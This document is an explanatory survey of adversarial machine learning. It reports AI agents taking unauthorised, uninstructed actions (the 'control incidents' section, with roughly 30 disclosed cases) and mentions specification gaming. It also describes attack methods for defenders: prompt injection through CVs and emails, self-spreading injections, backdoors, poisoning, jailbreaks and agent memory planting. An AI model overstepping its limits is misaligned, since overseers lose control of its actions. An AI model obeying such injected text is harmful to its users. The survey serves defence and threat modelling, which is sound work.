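# Adversarial machine learning as a cybersecurity problem: threat models, defences and governance

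## Why systems that learn from data need their own security analysis

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks that exploit the way a system learns from data, and of defences against them. Machine learning produces programs whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules that someone wrote down, which gives attackers openings that conventional software lacks. They may corrupt the examples, craft inputs that the program gets wrong, or extract private information from its answers. The field developed around spam filters in the early 2000s, moved to image recognition a decade later, and now includes chatbots and software agents that browse the web and run commands. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces these attacks to the "statistical, data-based nature"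 of learning systems and treats them as an addition to the threats that all software faces.

### Models, training data and systems

A spam filter shows the parts in their simplest form. Its makers collect a large number of messages and mark each one as spam or legitimate. These marked messages are the training data. A training program works through them and produces a model, which takes in a new message and returns a verdict. In early filters the learning was little more than counting. The "naive Bayes" filter that Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, analysed counts how often each word turns up in spam and how often in legitimate mail, and then scores a new message by adding up the evidence:

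log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

Here P is probability, and Σ sums over the words the filter checks. A word ten times as common in spam as in legitimate mail multiplies the odds of spam by ten, and one ten times as common in legitimate mail divides them by ten. The filter blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. Its list of suspicious words comes from counting words in both kinds of mail, and nobody writes it by hand.

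Training produces numbers called the model's weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. A naive Bayes spam filter has a few weights for each word, while a large language model, the kind behind a chatbot, has billions. The language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. In NIST's terms, the spam filter is predictive AI because it classifies or forecasts, and the language model is generative AI because it produces new content.

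A model does nothing useful alone. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security practitioners, researchers and lawyers, uses "AI model" for the learned parameters and "AI system" for the whole that contains them, including sensors, hardware, hand-written rules and the software that prepares the inputs. The system around a spam filter includes a mail server, a quarantine folder and perhaps a button for reporting spam, whose clicks feed back into the training data. The system around an office assistant's language model includes the developer's standing instructions, the documents the assistant looks up, and tools such as a mailbox and a calendar. When the model itself chooses and carries out actions through such tools, the system is an AI agent. An attack can enter through one part of a system and do its damage in another.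 For example, a language model produces only text, and a badly chosen sentence can go out by e-mail only if the system around the model can send it.

### The vocabulary of security

Security specialists aim to protect three properties. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to information can get it, integrity means that a system and its data stay correct and free of tampering, and availability means that people can use the system when they need it. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) applied integrity and availability to learned systems, using a network intrusion detector as an example. An attack on the detector's integrity makes an intrusion pass as normal traffic. An attack on its availability causes so many errors, including false alarms, that the detector becomes useless and its operators may switch it off. For a spam filter, the corresponding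 failures would be letting a scam into the inbox and blocking large numbers of legitimate invoices. The filter's confidentiality would fail if an outsider could use its classifications to work out the contents of the private emails it was trained on. Researchers in this field mostly call confidentiality "privacy", as Vassilev and colleagues note, and the term covers secrets about the model as well as those in its training data.

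A vulnerability is any condition or behaviour that lets someone break a security policy, written or unwritten. Musser and colleagues take this definition from existing practice in vulnerability disclosure. It covers more than bugs, because a vulnerability can also come from a design decision or from an unexpected interaction between two systems that each work correctly. A control is any technical or organisational measure that reduces a risk, either by removing the underlying flaw (remediation) or by making an attack less likely or less harmful while the flaw remains (mitigation). The risk that remains after all controls are in place is the residual risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

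When ordinary software has a flaw, the vendor usually hopes to remediate it by correcting the faulty code and shipping a patch. Musser and colleagues expect AI security to rely more on mitigation, because developers often cannot fully remove a flaw from a trained model. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) add that some vulnerabilities are inherent to the model or its training data, and that AI behaviour is generally more opaque and harder to predict than that of other computer systems. Vassilev and colleagues point out that cryptography often rests on formal proofs of security under stated conditions, while the widely used learning algorithms have no such proofs, so engineers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work.

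### Data that react: spam filters

A learned model can be vulnerable to attack even when all of its code is correct. Researchers discovered the reasons one at a time, as machine learning spread to new uses.

Training assumes what Barreno and colleagues call stationarity, meaning that the data a model receives in use have the same distribution as its training data. Putting a spam filter into use breaks this assumption, because senders rewrite the messages it blocks. Dalvi and colleagues observed that methods for coping with gradual change do not solve this, since they allow the data to shift over time but do not allow the shift to depend on the classifier. Every word in a message affects the total in the formula above, so senders can change the total by changing their words.

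They therefore described filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own payoffs. The adversary alters a message only if it loses less by doing so than it gains from getting the message delivered. A spammer, for example, will not disguise an advertisement so heavily that it no longer sells the product. In their experiments on spam, a filter designed for this adversary could greatly outperform one trained in the standard way. The analysis assumed that each side knew the other's payoffs and that the adversary knew the filter completely. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and showed how an attacker without such knowledge might still learn enough about a simple filter to evade it. Keeping a filter secret therefore protected defenders less than it seemed to.

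By the mid-2000s, spammers and defenders were already adapting to each other on real mail servers. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, recounts how spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside pictures, which filters for written text could not read. Image spam arrived in large volumes in 2006 and 2007, and defenders responded by fingerprinting known images and using software to extract text from pictures. Spammers adapted again, and defenders turned to models trained on the images' visual features. Image spam has since declined, but other evasions continue, and researchers still study attacks on learned filters, as in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025).

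All of this concerned messages sent to a finished filter, but attackers could also tamper with the data a filter learned from. Vassilev and colleagues date the first of these poisoning attacks to 2006 for a system that recognised computer worms and to 2008 for spam classification. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues described the spam case in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They found that an adversary with access to only 1% of the training messages could render SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, useless, and that a more focused attack could keep a chosen person from receiving particular messages. Neither attack needed a programming error, because SpamBayes was designed to learn from mail that strangers had sent.

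### Inputs that nobody can test exhaustively: image recognition

Many later papers date the field from about 2014, which Biggio and Roli regard as a mistake because a decade of work came before it. The date comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which reported that deep neural networks, then the new leaders in image recognition, would misclassify a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. The paper named such pictures adversarial examples.

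One of their smaller experiments shows why ordinary testing had missed the problem. They trained a network to read handwritten digits, and it misread 1.64% of the digits in its test. They then searched for small changes to the images that caused errors. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, changes averaging 0.058 made the network misread every image in its training set. Random noise of strength 0.1, about 1.7 times as large, caused no errors, so testing the network with such noise would not have revealed the weakness.

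Testing every possible input is not feasible. A digit image in these experiments has 784 pixels, each with 256 possible shades, so there are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible images. A test set samples the images that people are likely to produce, which leaves an attacker free to search among the others. The attacker does not always need access to the target network, because images altered to mislead one network also misled others, at rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair.

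Researchers first guessed that adversarial examples arose from the extreme complexity of deep networks or their tendency to memorise training data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simpler explanation, arguing that deep networks are vulnerable because their designers made them behave in nearly linear ways, which makes them easier to train. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If each pixel can change by at most a small amount ε, the weights have average size m, and there are n pixels, the score can shift by as much as ε × m × n. The possible shift grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on each pixel stays fixed, and many invisible changes can therefore add up to a decisive one.

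Goodfellow and colleagues supported the argument with a very simple model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones, which people could still read easily. The result shows that deep networks are not the only models with this weakness, but it does not establish that near-linearity fully explains the weakness in deep networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) returns to the question for a standard type of image network, after more than ten years of attacks, defences and attempted explanations. The practical lesson, that a classifier can have excellent test results on naturally occurring data and still fail on other inputs, was easier to accept. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such a classifier to a "Potemkin village", a convincing front with little behind it.

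Research then grew quickly. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in two years. Vassilev and colleagues report more than 11,000 from 2021 to July 2024, though the two counts may differ in scope.

### Instructions and data in one stream: language models

People control language models by writing to them, which creates a weakness that spam filters and image classifiers didn't have. "Prompt injection", a term dating from 2022, means input that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains it by comparing it with SQL injection, an older flaw.

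In an SQL injection, text that a visitor types into a web page ends up running as a command in SQL, the language used to give commands to databases. The flaw has troubled websites for nearly thirty years, but developers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database does not run the text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document the system has fetched as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next. If a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, for example, an applicant can place text in a CV that works as an instruction to the model, and so obtain a recommendation without access to the recruiter's system. This is called an indirect prompt injection because the attack arrives in content that the model processes for someone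 else.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has, and that organisations should treat it as a residual risk. He bases this on how current models work and presents it as a strong likelihood. Developers train models to prioritise instructions over data, and they mark which text is which. These measures can make attacks harder, but in his view they add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none built in.

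The consequences of an attack depend on what the assistant is allowed to do. A model that only summarises mail can give a false summary, whereas an agent with access to a mailbox and a payment tool may let an attacker use both. Developers now also build protections into models to stop people from using them for harm, which gives attackers a target that earlier systems did not have. Vassilev and colleagues count attempts to get round these protections among the attacks that the field has to study.

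### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and accidents

Adversarial machine learning studies attacks on AI, in which the target is a learned system. These differ from accidents, which have no attacker, and from attacks with AI, which use a model as a tool against any kind of target. For example, a criminal who has a chatbot write convincing fraudulent e-mail is attacking the people who receive it, and there may be nothing wrong with what the chatbot learned.

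The NIST draft by Megas and colleagues divides the security problems into three categories. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Thwart" covers resisting attacks that use AI, and "Defend" covers using AI for defence, for instance to sort through security alerts. The project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, now uses "super intelligence" (SI) where the draft uses AI, but keeps the same categories. One event can fall under several of them. For example, a spam filter that learns from data is both a defensive tool and a target, and a message that a language model has written to evade it uses AI to attack an AI system.

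Accidental errors and deliberate attacks need to be measured differently. AI systems give confident wrong answers even when nobody is trying to cause them, and Vassilev and colleagues place such errors outside adversarial machine learning. An average error rate is a fair guide to accidents because it measures how often a system fails when nobody is attacking it, but it is little help in predicting how the system will perform against an attacker. A filter that lets through one scam in a thousand performs well if scams arrive at random, but a sender who finds the one that passes can send it to everybody.

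Conventional break-ins are another borderline case for adversarial machine learning. Barreno and colleagues used "attack" for action against the learner and "intrusion" for action against a computer, and Vassilev and colleagues likewise leave attacks on the surrounding platform to ordinary cybersecurity. Defenders cannot separate the two as easily, because a thief with a stolen password can copy a model's weights without knowing anything about machine learning.

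## How attacks on models are classified

Attacks on models vary widely, even excluding ordinary break-ins, and machine-learning researchers and security staff often use different names for them. NIST has worked on a common vocabulary since 2019. Its first draft (NIST, 2019) placed the new security problems in two phases, the training of a model and its later testing or use. Vassilev and colleagues replaced it with a new draft in March 2023 and completed final editions in January 2024 and March 2025. The 2025 edition, which is voluntary guidance, classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

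### The five dimensions

The type of system limits which attacks are possible. Vassilev and colleagues discuss evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive AI, which they say still dominated industrial use in early 2025. For generative AI, they discuss poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. One product can belong to both types, because developers also use generative models for predictive tasks such as judging whether a review is favourable. The recruiter's tool, for example, uses a language model to score job applications. Its output is a prediction, but it is open to prompt injection, so anyone assessing such a tool needs both halves of the taxonomy. Prompt injection would not have worked on an older program that only counted qualifications.

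Attacks can be classified by the stage of the model's life cycle at which the attacker acts. During training, an attacker may control part of the data, its labels, the model's parameters or the learning program's code. After deployment, the attacker works through the model's inputs and outputs. The damage may come much later than the attack. For example, an attacker can ruin a model's availability during training, but users normally notice only once the model is in service.

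The attacker's goal corresponds to the security property that the attack violates: availability, integrity or privacy. The 2025 edition defines an integrity attack more exactly, as one that makes the system fail at its intended task and produce the results the attacker wants. A privacy attack may leak the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), weights or training data. For generative AI, the 2025 edition adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around restrictions on what people may use the system for.

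An attacker's capabilities are what the attacker can change or submit. Vassilev and colleagues list six for predictive AI. Training data control lets an attacker insert or alter some of the training examples. An attacker with model control can change the parameters, and one with source code control can change the learning program or the outside libraries it relies on. Testing data control lets the attacker alter the inputs to a deployed model, and query access lets the attacker submit inputs and see the results. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction, because the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose their labels. A spammer is in this position when recipients decide which messages to mark as spam.

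The taxonomy treats knowledge of a system separately from the ability to alter it, so an attacker who can only read the source code or parameters has gained knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, architecture and training settings. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that this is a very strong assumption, which researchers make to test systems and defences against the worst case. The definition includes adaptive attacks, in which researchers state what the attacker knows about the defences. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and uses the same interface as everyone else, so Vassilev and colleagues call these attacks the most practical. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, and may know the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training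 data.

Under these definitions, an attack on a model with publicly downloadable weights counts as grey-box if the developer has kept the training data private, even though the attacker has every parameter. The term also covers attacks by outsiders who know only a model's general design. A claim that a defence resists grey-box attacks therefore means little unless the defence's developers state exactly what the attacker knew. An attacker who starts with only query access can also learn more about a model from its answers.

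### The main classes of attack

Evasion means changing an input to a deployed model so that the model gets it wrong. If f is the model, x an ordinary input and x′ the altered version, the attacker looks for an x′ that satisfies

f(x′) = t and d(x, x′) ≤ ε

where t is the answer the attacker wants, d measures the difference between two inputs, and ε is the largest difference the attacker can afford. For an image, d may measure changes in pixel values, and ε has to be small if the change is to escape notice. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which altered images caused autonomous vehicles to swerve into oncoming lanes and image classifiers to take stop signs for speed limit signs.

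Poisoning means tampering with training data or a model so that the resulting model misbehaves. In data poisoning, the attacker adds or alters training examples. The aim may be to make the model useless in general, which violates availability, or to make it fail on a few chosen inputs, which violates integrity. The second kind is called targeted poisoning in the taxonomy. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker cannot control the labels. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. This is most common in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. Any participant can send a harmful update, and the server may have no access to the data used to produce it.

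A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small pattern in the corner of a picture. The model can answer correctly whenever the trigger is absent, so a good score on an ordinary test set does little to rule out a backdoor. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training and testing data, because the attacker has to plant the trigger and later present it. They add that when a company pays someone else to train its model, the contractor may be able to introduce the backdoor through the source code instead.

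Energy-latency attacks are a newer threat to availability. The attacker submits inputs that make a model use unusually large amounts of time or energy, and does not need to know how the model works.

Privacy attacks extract protected facts about the training data or the model from the model's behaviour. Their targets differ, as a model trained on hospital records illustrates:

- Membership inference reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and so perhaps that the person was a patient.
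- Attribute inference reveals a sensitive detail of someone's record, such as a diagnosis.
- Data reconstruction recovers the content of records. When the attacker gets a generative model to reproduce its training data, the taxonomy calls this training data extraction.
- Property inference reveals facts about the data as a whole, such as the proportion of patients with a certain disease.

Cryptography can keep the records secret during training, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that the finished model may still leak information through its answers. Model extraction is a privacy attack on the model itself, in which the attacker uses queries to learn about its architecture or parameters.

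In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and writes to the model. The attacker may want forbidden content, private data or the developer's hidden instructions (prompt extraction, in the taxonomy's terms). In an indirect injection, such as the one in the applicant's CV, the victim is often a user who has done nothing unusual. SC Media, which interviewed Apostol Vassilev about the 2025 edition, highlighted its account of self-spreading injections, in which an assistant reads a malicious e-mail and then sends more malicious e-mails to everyone in its user's address book.

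A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through something they obtained from others, such as a ready-made model, a dataset or a software library. Few organisations train large models from scratch, and many adapt a model that another company built. A backdoor in that model could affect every product built on it.

| Class | Attacker's goal | Access needed | Property violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Make a deployed model misjudge a chosen input | Control over the input; often query access | Integrity |
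| Data poisoning | Spoil the model, or make it fail on chosen cases | Control over some training data | Availability or integrity |
| Model poisoning | Spoil or redirect the model | Control over its parameters | Availability or integrity |
| Backdoor | Make the model misbehave when a trigger appears | Control over training data, parameters or code, and a way to present the trigger | Integrity; for generative AI, also privacy |
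| Energy-latency attack | Slow the model down or raise its running costs | Query access | Availability |
| Privacy attack on training data | Learn facts about people or records in the data | Usually query access | Privacy |
| Model extraction | Learn the model's architecture or parameters | Query access | Privacy |
| Direct prompt injection | Make the model follow the user's instructions against the developer's wishes | Ordinary use of the system | Availability, integrity, privacy or limits on use |
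| Indirect prompt injection | Turn another person's assistant to the attacker's purpose | Control over content that the model reads | Availability, integrity or privacy |
| Misuse | Obtain output that the developer has restricted | Ordinary use, or the ability to train the model further | Limits on use |
| Supply-chain attack | Get a compromised component into other people's systems | Control over a model, dataset or library that others adopt | Depends on what the component does |

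### Where the headings overlap

The last column of the table shows a difficulty with the scheme. The 2025 edition includes an index, which NIST introduced so that readers could find and cite attacks precisely. Each attack has an identifier and stands under a heading for the violation it causes. For generative AI, the index has 20 entries under five headings but only 13 different identifiers, because several attacks appear more than once. Prompt injection appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, always with the same number. (In June 2025 Vassilev and colleagues reported an error on the page where the index begins, to be dealt with in a later revision, so the counts may change.)

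Prompt injection appears under several headings because it is a method, while most of the headings are harms. An applicant who hides instructions in a CV might use them to win a recommendation, to make the recruiter's tool reveal other people's applications, or to stop it producing any usable scores. The same method violates a different property in each case. This repetition helps a reader who wants to find every threat to privacy, but it causes trouble for an organisation that counts incidents by heading, since one injected document can belong under several headings and two analysts may choose differently.

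The identifiers follow no single rule. Prompt injection has the same identifier wherever it appears, but model poisoning has three, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain. "Black-box evasion" has a separate entry from "evasion", although the two differ in the attacker's knowledge. Two entries, "misaligned outputs" and "compromising connected resources", describe results that an attacker could achieve by various methods.

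"Supply chain" is another kind of heading, based on the route an attack takes. A compromised model from a supplier might leak data, fail on command or stop working, and the heading does not distinguish between these effects. It is still useful to people who choose and check suppliers, who may have no part in training or running the model. The coverage is uneven, however, because the chapter on generative AI discusses both data and model poisoning in the supply chain, while the index lists only model poisoning there.

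An analyst can avoid much of the ambiguity by recording all five dimensions and using the index only to look things up. In the CV example, the system is a generative model doing a predictive task, the attack takes place after deployment, the goal is a false recommendation (integrity), the attacker controls one document, and they probably have black-box knowledge. The record would be very different for a backdoored image classifier that a company downloads from a supplier. That attacker acted during training, controlled the model, may know it completely because they built it, and still needs a way to present the trigger after deployment. Security teams also use catalogues that arrange attacks differently, such as MITRE's ATLAS and the OWASP lists, and a full record is easier to translate into them than a heading alone.

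### "Misuse" and the dispute over content rules

The January 2024 edition had a class called "abuse", which became "misuse" in 2025. Vassilev told SC Media that the new name was meant to cover a wider range of exploits and to match other standards from NIST and elsewhere. According to SC Media, the class now includes jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its developer's content rules), data poisoning, and fine-tuning circumvention, in which further training removes a model's protections. The index, however, lists only prompt injection under misuse. "Abuse" is still a keyword in the 2025 edition and in the draft of its successor.

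Vassilev and colleagues classify misuse as an attack because the attacker gets round protections the developer has added. By this reasoning, a person who obtains instructions for fraud from a model with no protections has used it harmfully but has not attacked it, even if the instructions are identical to those an attacker would get from a protected model.

People in the field disagree about whether a jailbreak is a security breach. Those who think it is can cite Musser and colleagues, who define a vulnerability as anything that lets someone break a security policy. A developer who trains a model to refuse requests for malicious software has set a policy and built a control to enforce it. Someone who deliberately defeats that control resembles other attackers in intent and method. The weakness that lets them obtain forbidden text may also expose private data once the developer connects the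 model to a database.

The opposing argument is that when a user talks a chatbot into writing something forbidden, there is no immediate victim. Nobody's data leaks, other people can still use the service, and the model works as before for everyone else. The user was entitled to use the chatbot, and any harm comes later, when the user acts on the text. Content rules also cover much that is merely offensive or embarrassing to the company, and a security team that treated every lapse as a breach could overlook the serious ones. The disagreement is largely about whether a content rule is a security policy. The case for treating it as one is much stronger for a rule against helping to build weapons than for a rule against swearing.

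NIST uses a different division in its work on incident response. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people, separates cyberattacks that target AI systems from harms that arise from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide and is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. A jailbreak could go in either part, because the attacker targets the model's protections but the harm comes from misuse.

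The taxonomy and the incident plan need not conflict, because the taxonomy sorts attacks by method, while the plan has to sort incidents by the response they need. After a theft of records, someone must notify the people affected, whereas after a jailbreak the developer's main task is to strengthen the safeguard. A company can treat a jailbreak as an attack when it investigates how the safeguard failed, and still judge its seriousness by what the output would allow a person to do.

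### Agents and the 2026 draft

The 2025 edition has little on AI agents, with less than a page on their security. According to SC Media's summary, that section says agents are open to many of the attacks that work on language models, with added risk because they can do more. The edition's index has no category for agents. If an attacker got an agent to make a payment, the harm would be to integrity, but the only index entry that mentions connected resources is under privacy.

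NIST published a draft successor, NIST SP 2400-102 E2026, on 9 November 2026, with comments due by 18 December. Vassilev and colleagues say it builds on the earlier series, and they keep the hierarchy of learning methods, life-cycle stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge. The emphasis has moved to agents. NIST (2026) announced the draft as "focused on attacks on Agentic SI Systems" and the corresponding mitigations, and it adds an index of attacks on agents to the general one. US agencies now write "SI" for AI because of a recent executive order, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. NIST may revise the draft after the comments, and for now the 2025 edition remains the latest final version.

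A separate index can classify attacks by the actions an agent takes as a result, which a general list of model failures does poorly. Methods and harms will still overlap, because a single injected document can cause an agent to leak a file, send money or stop working.

Agents can also do damage that no attacker intended. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, from January 2026, named risks from adversarial data, as in indirect prompt injection, and from insecure models, such as poisoned ones. Both have a place in the taxonomy. It also named the risk that a model may harm security when nobody has interfered with it, for instance through specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal in a way the people who set it did not want. This last risk falls outside adversarial machine learning as the 2025 edition defines it, because there is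 no adversary.

In October 2026, NIST, with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, named such events "control incidents" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. The guide defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an agent therefore counts as instructed if a prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor caused its action, and the event is not primarily a control incident. The article also notes that a system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident, while the AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident. One event can be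 both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers. Other control incidents need not involve hacking, and examples include unauthorised payments and unauthorised operation of physical machinery.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga criticises the exclusion of instructed actions as a blind spot. By the article's count, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation between July and October 2026, and about half of them reached an outside party. The co-founder has a commercial interest in the subject. The agencies also wrote mainly for organisations that train and test agents, which need to know whether a model departed from its task by itself or because someone had tampered with it. Still, the co-founder has identified a practical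 problem with sorting incidents by cause. A company whose systems an agent has entered will see the same activity in its logs whether or not the agent was following an attacker's instructions. It has to respond before anyone knows which, and the agent's operator may hold the evidence that would settle the question.

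## How a defender builds a threat model

Nobody can defend one system equally well against every attack in a taxonomy. A defender narrows the list by building a threat model, which specifies what to protect, from whom, what access and knowledge the attacker has, and which harm to prevent. The procedure is the same for very different systems, such as a classifier that scores a bank's card payments for fraud and an office assistant that uses a language model to read incoming e-mail and send replies.

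### From a list of attacks to a model of one system

A defender starts with an inventory of assets. Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security vendor, advises companies to list every model, training pipeline and AI feature they use, including those that depend on another company's service. The inventory should also cover whatever an attacker could reach through the model. The bank's assets include its customers' money and transaction records, the model's weights and the ability to process payments. The assistant's assets include the mailbox, the address book and the user's reputation, because colleagues tend to trust messages from the user's account.

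The defender then draws the trust boundaries, which are the points where data or requests from people outside the defender's control enter a part of the system that acts on them. OpenClaw, for instance, is an open-source AI agent that people connect to their messaging apps and allow to run commands on their computers. Its published *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* draws five boundaries: at the chat channels, between users' sessions, around the tools the agent can run, around web pages and e-mail it fetches, and at the marketplace for add-ons. It also traces six flows of data through the system and notes what protects each one.

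Drawing boundaries can reveal that one is missing. In a report on OpenClaw security incidents, MITRE (2026) found that the agent kept web pages, its user's commands and add-on output in the same memory, with no trust levels or expiry dates. A stranger's text on a web page could therefore influence the agent long after it had read the page, with the same authority as an instruction from the user.

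The defender next lists the adversaries and the access each of them has. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a training company's guide, shows how the likely attacks depend on a system's exposure. Extraction and evasion are likely if the public can query the model, poisoning if its owner retrains it on users' data, and prompt injection that leads to real actions if a language model is connected to tools. The same criminal may have very different access to two systems. Anyone who knows the user's address can write to the e-mail assistant, whereas testing the bank's classifier requires a card, and a refusal may make that card useless.

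A threat model should describe each harm as a loss to someone. "Misclassification" is too vague, because a bank's fraud classifier can let a theft through or refuse a customer's rent payment. A stricter threshold stops more thefts but refuses more legitimate payments, so the bank has to decide how many refused customers it will accept for each theft it prevents.

A defender with good records can rank the threats by expected loss:

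expected yearly loss = successful attacks per year × average cost of one attack

Few organisations have such figures for attacks on AI, so most rate likelihood and impact in words and combine the two ratings. OpenClaw's maintainers describe 22 threats and rank 13 of them this way. Combining the ratings involves a lot of judgement. The maintainers rated both credential theft and unauthorised command execution as medium likelihood and critical impact, yet they ranked the first as a critical risk and the second as a high one. They may have had a good reason, but their table doesn't give it, so anyone who revises the ranking later will have to guess.

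Even an accurate expected loss can mislead. A thousand losses of £100 each year and a one-in-a-hundred annual chance of losing £10 million both average £100,000 a year, but only the second could ruin a small firm. Likelihoods also change as attackers respond to new defences by moving to whatever remains easiest, so defenders need to review their ranking after each major change in the controls.

Finally, the defender assigns controls to the threats and records the residual risk. OpenClaw's maintainers, for example, require a description file with every add-on in their marketplace but give it "low security value", and they rate virus scanning as highly effective only when it is switched on. They also record that new kinds of disguise can get past the pattern-matching scans and that nothing isolates an installed add-on from the agent's privileges. Isolating add-ons is one of their two most urgent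 recommendations. Until that work is finished, each user who installs an add-on carries the risk.

### MITRE ATLAS

Defenders who rely on their own imagination will miss attacks that have already happened to others. ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour, helps them find these attacks. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains it and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a knowledge base of tactics and techniques "grounded in real-world observations", and many security teams already use it to plan their defences.

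Both catalogues have the same structure. A tactic is what an attacker is trying to achieve at one stage, such as getting data out of an organisation. A technique is a way of achieving it, such as making an AI agent send the data through one of its tools. A mitigation is a security concept or type of technology that can stop a technique from succeeding. A case study describes step by step the techniques used in one attack or exercise.

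MITRE and Microsoft started ATLAS in 2020 under another name. When its website opened in June 2021, it had 30 techniques, 13 case studies and 16 tactics, 14 of which came from ATT&CK (MITRE, 2021). The data file for the May 2026 release has 16 tactics and 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). CyberDefenders counts 57 case studies in that release, and EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives 35 mitigations. Technique totals that include narrower sub-techniques range from about 170 to 178, depending on the source and date. Because MITRE now issues releases monthly, any count should include its date.

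The two tactics that ATLAS does not share with ATT&CK are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. AI Model Access covers reaching a model, from sending it queries to holding its weights. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as building a substitute model to practise on or making a backdoor. The remaining tactics are familiar to any security team, because an intruder who steals a password and moves through a company's network works in much the same way whether the target is a payroll file or a model. Defenders of an AI system therefore need both catalogues, though the two are becoming less distinct. In October 2026, MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announced that ATT&CK had gained techniques focused on AI.

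The case studies record the losses that attacks caused and the access they needed. MITRE (2023) describes one in which an attack on a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority led to losses of more than $77 million. CyberDefenders recount another in which Microsoft's own red team (specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission) got an internal model to approve cloud resources that it should have denied. The team had only query access and never touched the code. CyberDefenders call the case studies "real attacks on real systems", though this is only loosely true of the Microsoft exercise, which involved no criminals and caused no losses.

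MITRE has tried to make this distinction explicit. An early description, MITRE's *ATLAS*, said that the catalogue drew on real-world observations, demonstrations by red teams and academic research, without showing which evidence lay behind which technique. Since September 2025 each technique has had a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) define as follows:

- Feasible: researchers have shown that the technique works in a research or academic setting.
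- Demonstrated: a red team or a demonstration has shown that it works on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident.

The levels measure how strong the evidence is that a technique works outside the laboratory, not how often attackers use it or how much damage it does. A single known incident is enough for "Realized", and a technique that has caused only trivial incidents can rank above one that could empty a bank account but that only researchers have tried.

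### The 2026 additions on agents

MITRE added its first techniques for AI agents in 2025, with help from the security vendor Zenity. They include planting text in an agent's memory, changing its configuration and taking data out through its tools. The pace of additions has since increased. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with banks, technology companies and others that helped to add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 mitigations and more than 20 case studies, with a major focus on agents and language models. The project began in 2024, so some of this work predates 2026. It also produced a way to filter techniques by maturity and a faster process for reporting new incidents.

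The OpenClaw report of February 2026 was the first product of that process. MITRE's analysts examined four cases dated between 25 January and 3 February, matched each to techniques in ATLAS, and identified seven new techniques. They found that the most dangerous attacks might come from abuse of trust, configuration and autonomy as well as from programming errors. An outsider could combine an agent's ordinary features, such as reading a web page or running a command, to take control of the computer.

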